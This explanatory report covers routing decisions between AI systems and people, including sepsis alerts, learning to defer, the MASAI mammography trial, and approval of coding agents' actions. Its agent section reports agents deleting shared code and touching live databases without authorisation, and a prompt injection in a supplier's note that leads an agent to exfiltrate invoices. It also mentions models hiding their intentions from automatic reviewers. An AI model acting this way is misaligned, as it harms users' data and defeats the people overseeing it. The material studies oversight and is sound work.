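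### When a rejection doesn't reach everyone

A false alarm can also lead to a police response after reviewers have correctly rejected it. In October 2025, an AI system that searches school camera footage for guns raised an alert about a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to news reports, he had been holding an empty crisp packet. The school district's security staff reviewed the images, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal, reportedly unaware of the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him, but found no weapon.

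The reviewers quickly rejected the model's false alert, so this sign-off was a success by the measures used so far. But the alert had gone to more than one person, and the rejection didn't reach all of them in time. The maker of the system reportedly said that the process had functioned as intended, which may be true of the detection and the review but isn't true of the whole sequence from camera to police.

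The principal received the alert while the security staff were still reviewing it, so their rejection worked as a veto, which is useless if it arrives after the other person has acted. If the staff's approval had been required before she received the alert, their silence or rejection would have kept the police away.

Schools have a reason to alert everyone at once, because if the gun is real, a minute's delay for review could lead to deaths. But real guns are very rare. Suppose a district's cameras raise one false alert a week and one correct alert every five years. If every alert went straight to the police, armed officers would respond to about 260 students without guns for each student with one, and each of those responses could end in a shooting. A district could reasonably tell the principal at once, so that she can prepare to lock the doors, and call the police only after a reviewer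 confirms the alert.

Hospitals face a milder form of the same problem whenever an alert goes to two people. In a system like the one Tarabichi and colleagues tested, where a doctor and a pharmacist receive the same alert, the doctor could examine the patient and reject the alert while the pharmacist is preparing the antibiotic. The software should therefore record who received each alert and send them any rejection by the same route. It should also show the doctor which recipients haven't opened the rejection, so that she can telephone them.

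## Routing cases between the system and a person

A nurse who has to check every alert spends much of her time on cases the system would have got right without her. A hospital could instead let the system decide some cases alone and have its staff handle the rest. Deferral is a rule by which the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it.

An alert sends the nurse the patients most likely to have sepsis, while a deferral sends her the ones the system is most likely to get wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated model puts one man's risk at 97% and another's at 50%. The first man triggers an alert, but the system should defer the second to the nurse, because either answer about him has a 50% chance of being wrong.

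### When to defer

The system should defer a case when its own expected error exceeds the person's expected error plus the cost of review:

$$e_{\text{system}}(x) > e_{\text{person}}(x) + r$$

Here *x* is the case and *r* is the cost of one review, measured in errors. A hospital that would put up with one extra error to save 100 reviews has an *r* of one percentage point. (Horvitz's rule for asking makes a similar comparison, but there the person approves or rejects a proposed action, and here she decides the case herself.)

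Suppose 1,000 cases fall into three groups, people err on 6% of the cases in each group, and *r* is one percentage point. The system should then defer to a person any case where its expected error is above 7%.

| Group | Cases | System's error rate | Errors if the system decides | Errors if people decide | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 1% | 7 | 42 | System |
| Middle | 200 | 8% | 16 | 12 | People |
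| Hard | 100 | 30% | 30 | 6 | People |
| All | 1,000 | | 53 | 60 | |

The system alone makes 53 errors, and people alone make 60. Routing cases between them results in 7 + 12 + 6 = 25 errors and requires 300 reviews. Those reviews count as 3 more errors, which brings the total for routing to 28, still far below the other two.

Most of the gain comes from reviewing the 100 hard cases, which prevents 24 errors. Reviewing the 200 in the middle prevents only 4 more and costs as much as 2 errors. A hospital that has staff for only 100 reviews would make 29 errors, compared with 25 if it could do all 300.

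The assumption that people err on only 6% of the hard cases is optimistic, because cases that are difficult for a system are often difficult for people too, as in the colorectal study described earlier. If people err on 20% of the hard cases, routing results in 7 + 12 + 20 = 39 errors. The system should still defer those cases, because its 30% error rate on them is more than 21%. If people err on more than 29% of the hard cases, the system should keep them.

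### From rejection to learned deferral

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should refuse to answer. In its general form, which *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) sets out, the classifier should reject a case when its expected loss is at least the cost of rejecting, *c*. For a yes-or-no question where a wrong answer costs 1 and *p* is the probability that the answer is yes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule as

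$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } p > 1-c \\ \text{reject} & \text{if } c \le p \le 1-c \\ \text{no} & \text{if } p < c \end{cases}$$

If *c* is 0.2, the classifier answers yes when *p* is above 0.8, answers no when *p* is below 0.2, and rejects the cases in between. Its estimates of *p* only have to fall on the correct side of each threshold. For example, the answer is yes whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96.

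Chow's rule uses the same *c* for every case, as if whoever receives the rejected cases were equally good at all of them. Suppose people err on 40% of the hard cases in the example. A rejection rule with its threshold still at 7% sends those cases to people anyway, and the total is 7 + 12 + 40 = 59 errors, more than the system makes alone. A rule that accounts for where people do badly leaves the hard cases with the system, which brings the total to 49.

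In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues trained a model that adapts to the strengths and weaknesses of the person it defers to. It was more accurate than a model that had learned only to reject cases, whatever share of cases the two models passed on. The best models that learned to defer also outperformed both the person alone and an ordinary classifier alone.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag proposed a method that trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. The model scores each possible answer and the option to defer to a person. For each past case, training raises the score of the right answer. If the person also got that case right, training raises the "defer" score too. For a new case, the model gives the answer with the highest score, or defers to the person if "defer" scores highest.

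For example, suppose 100 past patients look identical in the data, 70 of them had sepsis, and doctors judged 80 of the 100 correctly, perhaps because they could see the patients. If the model answers "sepsis" for all of them, it is right 70% of the time. Training pushes the scores for "sepsis", "no sepsis" and "defer" towards the proportions 70 : 30 : 80, so the model defers. If the doctors had judged only 60 correctly, the model would answer "sepsis" itself. To account for the burden of review, *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes adding a fixed penalty for every deferral, even when the person is right.

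Mozannar and Sontag proved that their training objective is consistent, which roughly means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, it leads to the best possible deferral rule. But the hospital needs a record of its doctors' decisions, and that record goes out of date. Once the system decides the easy cases alone, nobody collects new evidence on how well doctors would do on them.

### Several experts, on changing shifts

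Deferring to a person is harder for a system to learn when it must choose among several experts, such as the doctors in a hospital, than when there is only one. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that training with several experts tends to produce a classifier that is worse at the task itself. With a single expert, this happens only under specific conditions. They trace the problem to the classifier having to learn which expert to trust as well. Their remedy, called PiCCE, uses the evidence on each case to pick one reliable expert, which makes the training problem much like the single-expert one.

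The available experts and their accuracy can also change over time. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, point out that clinicians work shifts and may become less accurate as they tire. Their algorithm learns as cases arrive and considers only the experts available at that moment. It gets feedback only on the option it chose, so if it sends a case to one doctor, it gets no information about whether another would have been right.

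The algorithm's average performance provably approaches that of the best fixed rule over time, though possibly slowly. Over *T* cases, the total shortfall grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), so the upper bound on the average shortfall per case shrinks as *T*^(−1/3). Making that bound ten times tighter takes a thousand times as many cases. The bound shrinks faster under a stricter assumption about the scores.

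The algorithm chooses at random in a small share of cases so that it can learn about options it would otherwise ignore. The options include every possible answer and every available expert, so a hospital that used the algorithm unchanged would occasionally give a patient a random diagnosis. The hospital could limit the random choices to sending extra cases to doctors, but the algorithm would then learn less about the system's own answers.

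### The MASAI trial

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI system could choose which mammograms need a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues write in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) that, as far as they knew, it was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening.

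Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The vendor had calibrated the scores so that each would go to about a tenth of scans.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas |
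|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they were supposed to read the scan before switching on the marks, as with the second-reader software described earlier. For the riskiest 1% of scans, their instructions were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software failed to score a scan, two radiologists read it as usual.

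*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
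| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In MASAI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, but this figure doesn't show how many hours they saved. AI can also create work elsewhere in a screening programme, because radiologists have to settle disagreements in consensus meetings. MASAI had only slightly more of these meetings in the AI group (2,023) than in the other group (1,958).

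The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the upper limit of 18% is just within that margin. This is good evidence that the AI arrangement isn't much worse than double reading, but it doesn't establish that women had fewer interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. In absolute terms, the range is from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more per 1,000 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

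The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the 76 extra cancers that radiologists found at screening. Even with 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78%. The benefit therefore depends largely on whether finding those extra cancers helped the women who had them, since some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found some reassurance in the types of cancer, because 53 of the extra cancers were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should show whether fewer women go on to develop advanced cancers.

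In MASAI, the AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and radiologists made the final decisions. They recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk category, despite being instructed to recall nearly all of them. Because a radiologist still read every scan, MASAI did not test whether an AI system can make these decisions alone.

The trial also can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the marks and scores that radiologists saw. Removing the second reader from more than 90% of scans is unlikely to increase detections by itself, so the extra detections probably came from the marks, the scores or both. Triage may even have caused some cancers to be missed. If the marks and scores added 100 detections and removing second readers lost 24, the trial would show the same gain of 76. In that case, a clinic that bought only the triage function would find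 fewer cancers than before.

A trial with four randomised groups could settle this: double reading with and without AI support, and triage with and without that support. Until someone runs one, a programme that wants to match MASAI's results should copy the whole arrangement. Its results could still differ, because MASAI used one AI product and one make of scanner, and nearly all of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening.

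### Scans that nobody reads

A programme would save far more work if the system cleared low-risk scans without a radiologist reading them. If about 70% of MASAI's scans scored 1 to 7, as the calibration intended, this would have removed roughly another 37,000 readings and raised the saving from 44% to nearly 80%. Any cancer in those scans would then go unnoticed until the woman had symptoms or came back for her next screening.

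Researchers have mostly studied this by simulation. They take old scans with known outcomes, let the AI decide some of them, and use the radiologists' original decisions for the rest. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies, including three such simulations from Germany (Leibig and colleagues), Denmark (Lauritzen and colleagues) and Sweden (Dahlblom and colleagues).

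| | Germany | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 82,851 | 114,421 | 14,772 |
| AI dismisses | Confidently normal scans | Scores below 5 | Scores of 3 or less |
| AI recalls by itself | Confidently abnormal scans | Scores above 9.989 | None |
| Radiologists per remaining scan | One | Two | Two |
| Cancers found per 1,000, routing | 30.3 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, radiologists only | 29.4 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
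| Women recalled, routing | 8.5% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Women recalled, radiologists only | 9.3% | 2.5% | 3.6% |

The German simulation is the closest real parallel to the worked example, because it also tested the AI and the radiologists separately. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that the AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, while the average radiologist had 87.2% and 93.4%. Routing scans between them reached 89.8% and 94.4%. Routing improved on the radiologists even though the AI alone was worse on both measures, because the AI handled the scans it was good at. The AI could have dismissed 63% of the scans as normal.

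But that comparison was easier than MASAI's, because the simulation used only the first radiologist's decision, while German screening normally has two readers. In the two simulations that compared routing with double reading, routing found slightly fewer cancers, about 11 fewer in Denmark and 6 fewer in Sweden. The Swedish loss was statistically significant. The Danish rule would also have spared about 540 women a recall and saved readings. People could reasonably disagree about whether those benefits justify finding fewer cancers.

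Sossavi and colleagues also pooled the triage studies and found no significant change in cancer detection (a ratio of 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07) and 11% fewer recalls. But this average combines MASAI, where a radiologist read every scan, with simulations in which many scans went unread, so it only weakly supports leaving scans unread. The simulations also assume that radiologists would read the remaining scans the same way without the easy ones mixed in.

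### How routing fails

A routing rule relies on the system's estimate of its own error. Suppose the system in the worked example estimates its error on the hard cases at 3% instead of 30%. It keeps those cases, and total errors rise from 25 to 49. A reviewer might notice some of these mistakes under ordinary sign-off, but here no reviewer sees the cases. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors.

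Language models' stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether they are right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments that teamed 23 experienced players with 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the people and the AI disagreed, the AI's confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. In one match, an agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ.

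The players could also do the routing themselves by muting an agent, which stopped it from answering for the team. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing this than they would have with their agents always active. Teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone with perfect foresight, but 73% of the mutings came too late, when the agent might already have lost the team points. Quiz players hear the right answer within seconds. Staff in a screening programme would probably be much slower to withdraw their trust, because the programme may wait two years to learn that it missed a cancer.

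One safeguard is to send human reviewers a random sample of the cases the system would normally keep. The sample has to be fairly large. If the system's error rate on easy cases rose from 1% to 5%, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 errors instead of 3, which is a clear difference. A sample of 60 would contain about 3 instead of fewer than 1, which could easily be chance. The reviewers' answers aren't enough to identify the errors. Reviewers who err on 6% of cases would make about 18 mistakes in a sample of 300, so most of their disagreements with a good system would be their own errors. The hospital has to check the disagreements against later test results.

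A rule can also stop working because the cases change. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently in two London screening services in 2023, using a threshold they had set on 2016 data. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, which lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

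The system ranked scans by risk about as well as before, so only the threshold was wrong. A change of equipment can have a similar effect. In Kelly and colleagues' older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those scanned on the older model.

Excess recalls are easy to spot because they create work. A shift towards lower scores would send fewer scans to a second reader, and staff might welcome it. Scores in MASAI shifted this way, with only 7.2% of scans scoring 10 when the vendor's calibration implied about 10%. The trial's results suggest that this did no harm, but the same shift would be more worrying in a programme that left low-risk scans unread. Missed cancers are also too rare to reveal such a shift quickly. Kelly and colleagues' 9,266 cases included only 73 cancers found at screening, and the figures varied considerably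 from week to week.

Finally, routing changes the mix of cases the reviewer sees. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 women screened have a detectable cancer, and the system correctly dismisses 630 healthy women. The radiologist then reads 370 scans with 6 cancers among them, nearly three times the usual rate. She may become quicker to recall women, or she may tire sooner because so few scans are straightforward, so an error rate measured on the ordinary mix of cases may no longer apply to her. Reading the remaining 37% of scans could also take well over 37% of the time needed to read them all.

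The MASAI researchers tried to use this effect by showing radiologists the risk scores, so that the radiologists would be slower to recall women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high ones. Hernström and colleagues call this a beneficial bias. It may have contributed to the good results, but the trial can't show how much. The same bias would do harm wherever the score was wrong.

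A programme could protect its reviewers by mixing easy scans in with the hard ones without telling them which are which. This would require extra readings, but the easy scans could also serve as the random sample for checking the system.

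## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with software tools. Unlike a sepsis alert, which prompts a nurse to act, an agent requests permission to act itself. A coding agent, for example, may request permission to install a package, delete a file or send data to another computer. Ignoring a correct sepsis alert delays a patient's treatment, whereas a developer who approves a harmful request lets the agent do the harm, often within seconds.

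Most sepsis alerts are false, so the nurse is looking for the few patients who need treatment. Most of an agent's requests are harmless, so the developer is looking for the few she should refuse. She may have to decide dozens or hundreds of times a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). (Claude Code is the company's coding agent.)

### Four arrangements for one coding task

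Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete old test accounts from an online shop's software. The agent takes 200 actions, such as reading code, writing a script and testing it. In one of these actions, it makes the serious mistake of running the script on the live database, and the script deletes real customers' accounts.

| Arrangement | What the developer sees | When she can still prevent the harm | Decisions |
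|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Every command before it runs | Just before the script runs | 200 |
| Approval of a plan | A list of intended steps | Before work starts, if the plan mentions the live database | 1, plus 1 per revision |
| Free action within set limits | Only requests to go beyond the limits | Just before the script runs, if the live database is outside the limits | About 14 |
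| Monitoring with interruption | A running record of what the agent does | Until the script finishes, if she notices in time | None required, but she has to keep watching |

The figure of 14 comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project's files but can't normally reach the internet. In an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720, or about 14 in every 200, needed approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

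Approving each action gives the developer the most chances to stop the mistake, but it takes a lot of time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people took a median of 16 seconds to answer a short approval prompt and 33 seconds to answer one that explained the consequences. At those speeds, 200 approvals would take between 54 minutes and nearly two hours, which is perhaps long enough for the developer to write the script herself.

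Approving a plan takes one decision and lets the user correct a misunderstanding, for instance if she wanted old test accounts archived rather than deleted. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command. For example, the user might approve a plan to "delete old test accounts" because that is what she asked for, but the agent later fills in the wrong database address.

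The safety of set limits depends on where the developer draws them. If the agent can reach the live database from inside the sandbox, it runs the script without asking her. Actions inside the limits should therefore be easy to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and deletions that go to a recycle bin.

Monitoring works best when mistakes unfold slowly. A developer who sees the agent rewriting the wrong part of the program can stop it after two minutes instead of twenty, but a script that deletes accounts may finish in a second, too fast for her to stop it. She also has the same trouble staying alert as the driver of a self-driving car. If she does nothing, the action goes ahead, as it does when a person holds a veto.

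Developers can combine the arrangements. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks altogether. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers set limits beforehand, plan jointly with the agent, watch it work, and review the result afterwards. In the example, a review afterwards would reveal the deleted customer records, but the shop could restore them only if it had a backup.

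### Levels defined by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers design it to operate without the user. They describe five levels, each named after the user's role, and apply all five to the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | How the user can intervene |
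|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and researches, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on request | Directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work on the plan and divide the tasks | Edits the agent's work or takes it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which topics to explore further | Pauses it, comments and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but asks for passwords and for approval of important choices | Answers its requests |
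| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so the model, its tools and the computer are the same at every level of autonomy. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

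Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, which describe a single decision, these describe a whole working relationship. The four arrangements don't all fit them neatly. Free action within limits is close to level 4. Plan approval is level 2 if the user edits the plan herself and level 3 if she asks the agent to change it. A developer who approves every action is an approver in name, but Feng and colleagues would rate her agent as low in autonomy because it can do nothing without her. Monitoring with interruption differs from level 5 because an observer can only switch the agent off, while a developer who interrupts usually gives it new instructions and lets it continue. Anyone who uses the levels should therefore also state how often the agent has to ask.

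Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level by running it alone on a set of tasks, then adding user involvement until its success rate passes a threshold. This would show how much help the agent needs to succeed, which may be less than it needs to be safe. The agent in the example could delete the test accounts without help but also delete customers' accounts.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But the difference between levels 4 and 5 largely disappears if the user approves whatever the agent asks to do. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep users from doing this.

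### What developers' records show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval.

Many users also avoid permission requests. By August 2026, 62% had switched off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. This permission allows Codex to run almost any program.

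Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. In the paper, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

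Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing their method, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) makes a similar, more general argument that delegating a lot and recovering quickly may be better oversight than delegating a little and checking nothing.

The interruptions are weak evidence that experienced users prevent harm, though. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done so. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session,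 so part of the change may be due to which users stayed.

People also differ in how closely they supervise agents. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of software practitioners said they let an agent run with little active monitoring, while 30.8% said they reviewed its changes step by step.

Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval or confirmation in only 11%. Claude itself classified the reasons for both stops and interruptions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

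Agents stop much less often when a second AI system answers the permission requests. In the Codex snapshot, only 3 of 10,000 actions ended with a question to the user. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that about 7% of chats with the coding tool Cursor were interrupted at least once under such a system. The two figures may describe similar behaviour, because if each action has a 3 in 10,000 chance of stopping the agent, about 6% of 200-action tasks will include a stop.

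### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through requests by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate doesn't show it. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests that users refuse, and *b* the share of harmless requests that they refuse. Then

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - h \cdot c - (1-h) \cdot b$$

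Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A careful user and a careless one can have the same approval rate:

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, of 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused, of 9,990 | 291 | 299 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Harmful requests approved | 1 | 9 |

A user who never made a mistake would approve 99.9% of these requests, and one who never read them would approve 100%. Codex's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests from inside OpenAI, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. In separate tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent went too far, such as irreversible deletions.

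The approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because harmful requests are probably rare. In the Codex snapshot, the reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests, or about 1%, and some of those may have been harmless. If Claude Code's requests are similar, users who refuse 3% could be stopping every harmful one, provided they refuse the right ones. The rate would prove carelessness if harmful requests were much more common. If 10% were harmful, for example, users would be approving at least 7 harmful requests in every 100.

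The same applies to the 39% of plans that users reject. Anthropic takes this rate as a sign that people examine plans more closely, but a developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, which doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous step.

### Experiments with harmful requests

To measure how many harmful requests people refuse, researchers have to know which ones are harmful. Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.) Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its own automatic reviewer. Its published totals imply these results:

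| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the 937 that auto mode blocked alone.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the alert fatigue found in hospitals, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. None of the testers had code of their own to protect, and a developer working on her company's live database would probably read more carefully. The results also don't include how many harmless requests the testers refused, so they give *c* but not *b*.

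Anthropic's earlier test of auto mode was less favourable. The company keeps a log of incidents in which agents took actions nobody had authorised, such as deleting shared code and attempting changes to a live database. Auto mode missed about nine of 52 real cases of this kind (17%), and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary requests. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

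Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these percentages depend on how many sessions the systems flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 1,000 sessions of each kind, with six harmful ones in each. If the systems flagged 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. Users also choose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the task is.

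In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant approval requests, but he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it and asks for more independent confirmation. He also describes an attack that he doubts any automatic reviewer could stop, in which an outside software package tells the agent to fetch some files with a second package, which then steals data. Trębacz and colleagues add that their reviewer doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

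A request for approval can look harmless when the harm depends on earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved this recipient, and nothing in the file's name suggests a problem.

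They tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
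| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last prompt of the invoice example, people read that the agent had built the file from the full invoices and would now send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have reduced harmful approvals further, but the adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence statement.

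Even with the short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, although Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous. The volunteers had nothing else to do, and half the requests they saw were harmful. If they behaved the same way when only 10 of 10,000 requests were harmful, replacing the short description with the consequence statement would stop about three more harmful requests and about 580 more harmless ones. With so few harmful requests, people would probably become less suspicious and refuse fewer of both kinds.

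### How people delegate and check

Before a person can approve an agent's actions, she has to decide to give it the task. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Delegating or Doing?* with 73 students who completed 16 website management tasks, such as creating a post or deleting a user. One group of 25 could use either the site's management pages or an AI assistant. Another 25 had the same options but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The remaining 23 had only the management pages.

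The instruction raised use of the assistant only modestly. Some instructed students gave it many tasks and others hardly used it. Across both groups with an assistant, differences between people accounted for about half the variation in use. The instructed group clicked less than the group without an assistant (5.7 clicks per task against 10.0), but the groups didn't differ significantly in speed.

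Students also didn't clearly use the assistant less for riskier tasks. They averaged 0.39 messages to it per deletion and 0.25 per update, and the differences between types of task weren't statistically significant. But Dizon and colleagues counted messages, not errors. A student might send two messages about a deletion because she was being careful, so we can't tell from the count whether students delegated wisely.

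*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems that performed better when a person could steer the agent than when it ran alone. Dizon and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on plan approval, *Plan-Then-Execute* by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, in which people inspected an agent's plan for everyday tasks such as booking flights and could intervene as the agent worked. The agents did well when the plan was good and the user stayed involved during execution. Plans that only looked plausible caused problems, so approving a plan at the start is probably not enough.

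Staying involved doesn't guarantee that a person checks the right thing either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent on a task in which the researchers had planted a defect. They read code, ran tests and sent further instructions, but this alone didn't show whether they had considered what could go wrong. One participant assumed the solution was correct because the available tests passed. Another asked the agent to write the tests. This can work, but an agent that has misunderstood the task may write tests with the same misunderstanding. In the online shop, a test on 50 sample accounts would pass whether or not the script was about to run on the live database.

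*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends grouping an agent's actions by goal and asking the user to step in when the agent departs from her instructions, instead of asking about each action. The shop's developer would see one question, when the agent first tries to connect to a database other than the test copy. Dizon and colleagues would add safeguards that don't rely on the user being cautious, such as previews and reversible deletions. The shop's software could hide deleted accounts for 30 days before erasing them, which would protect customers even if the developer clicked "approve" without reading.

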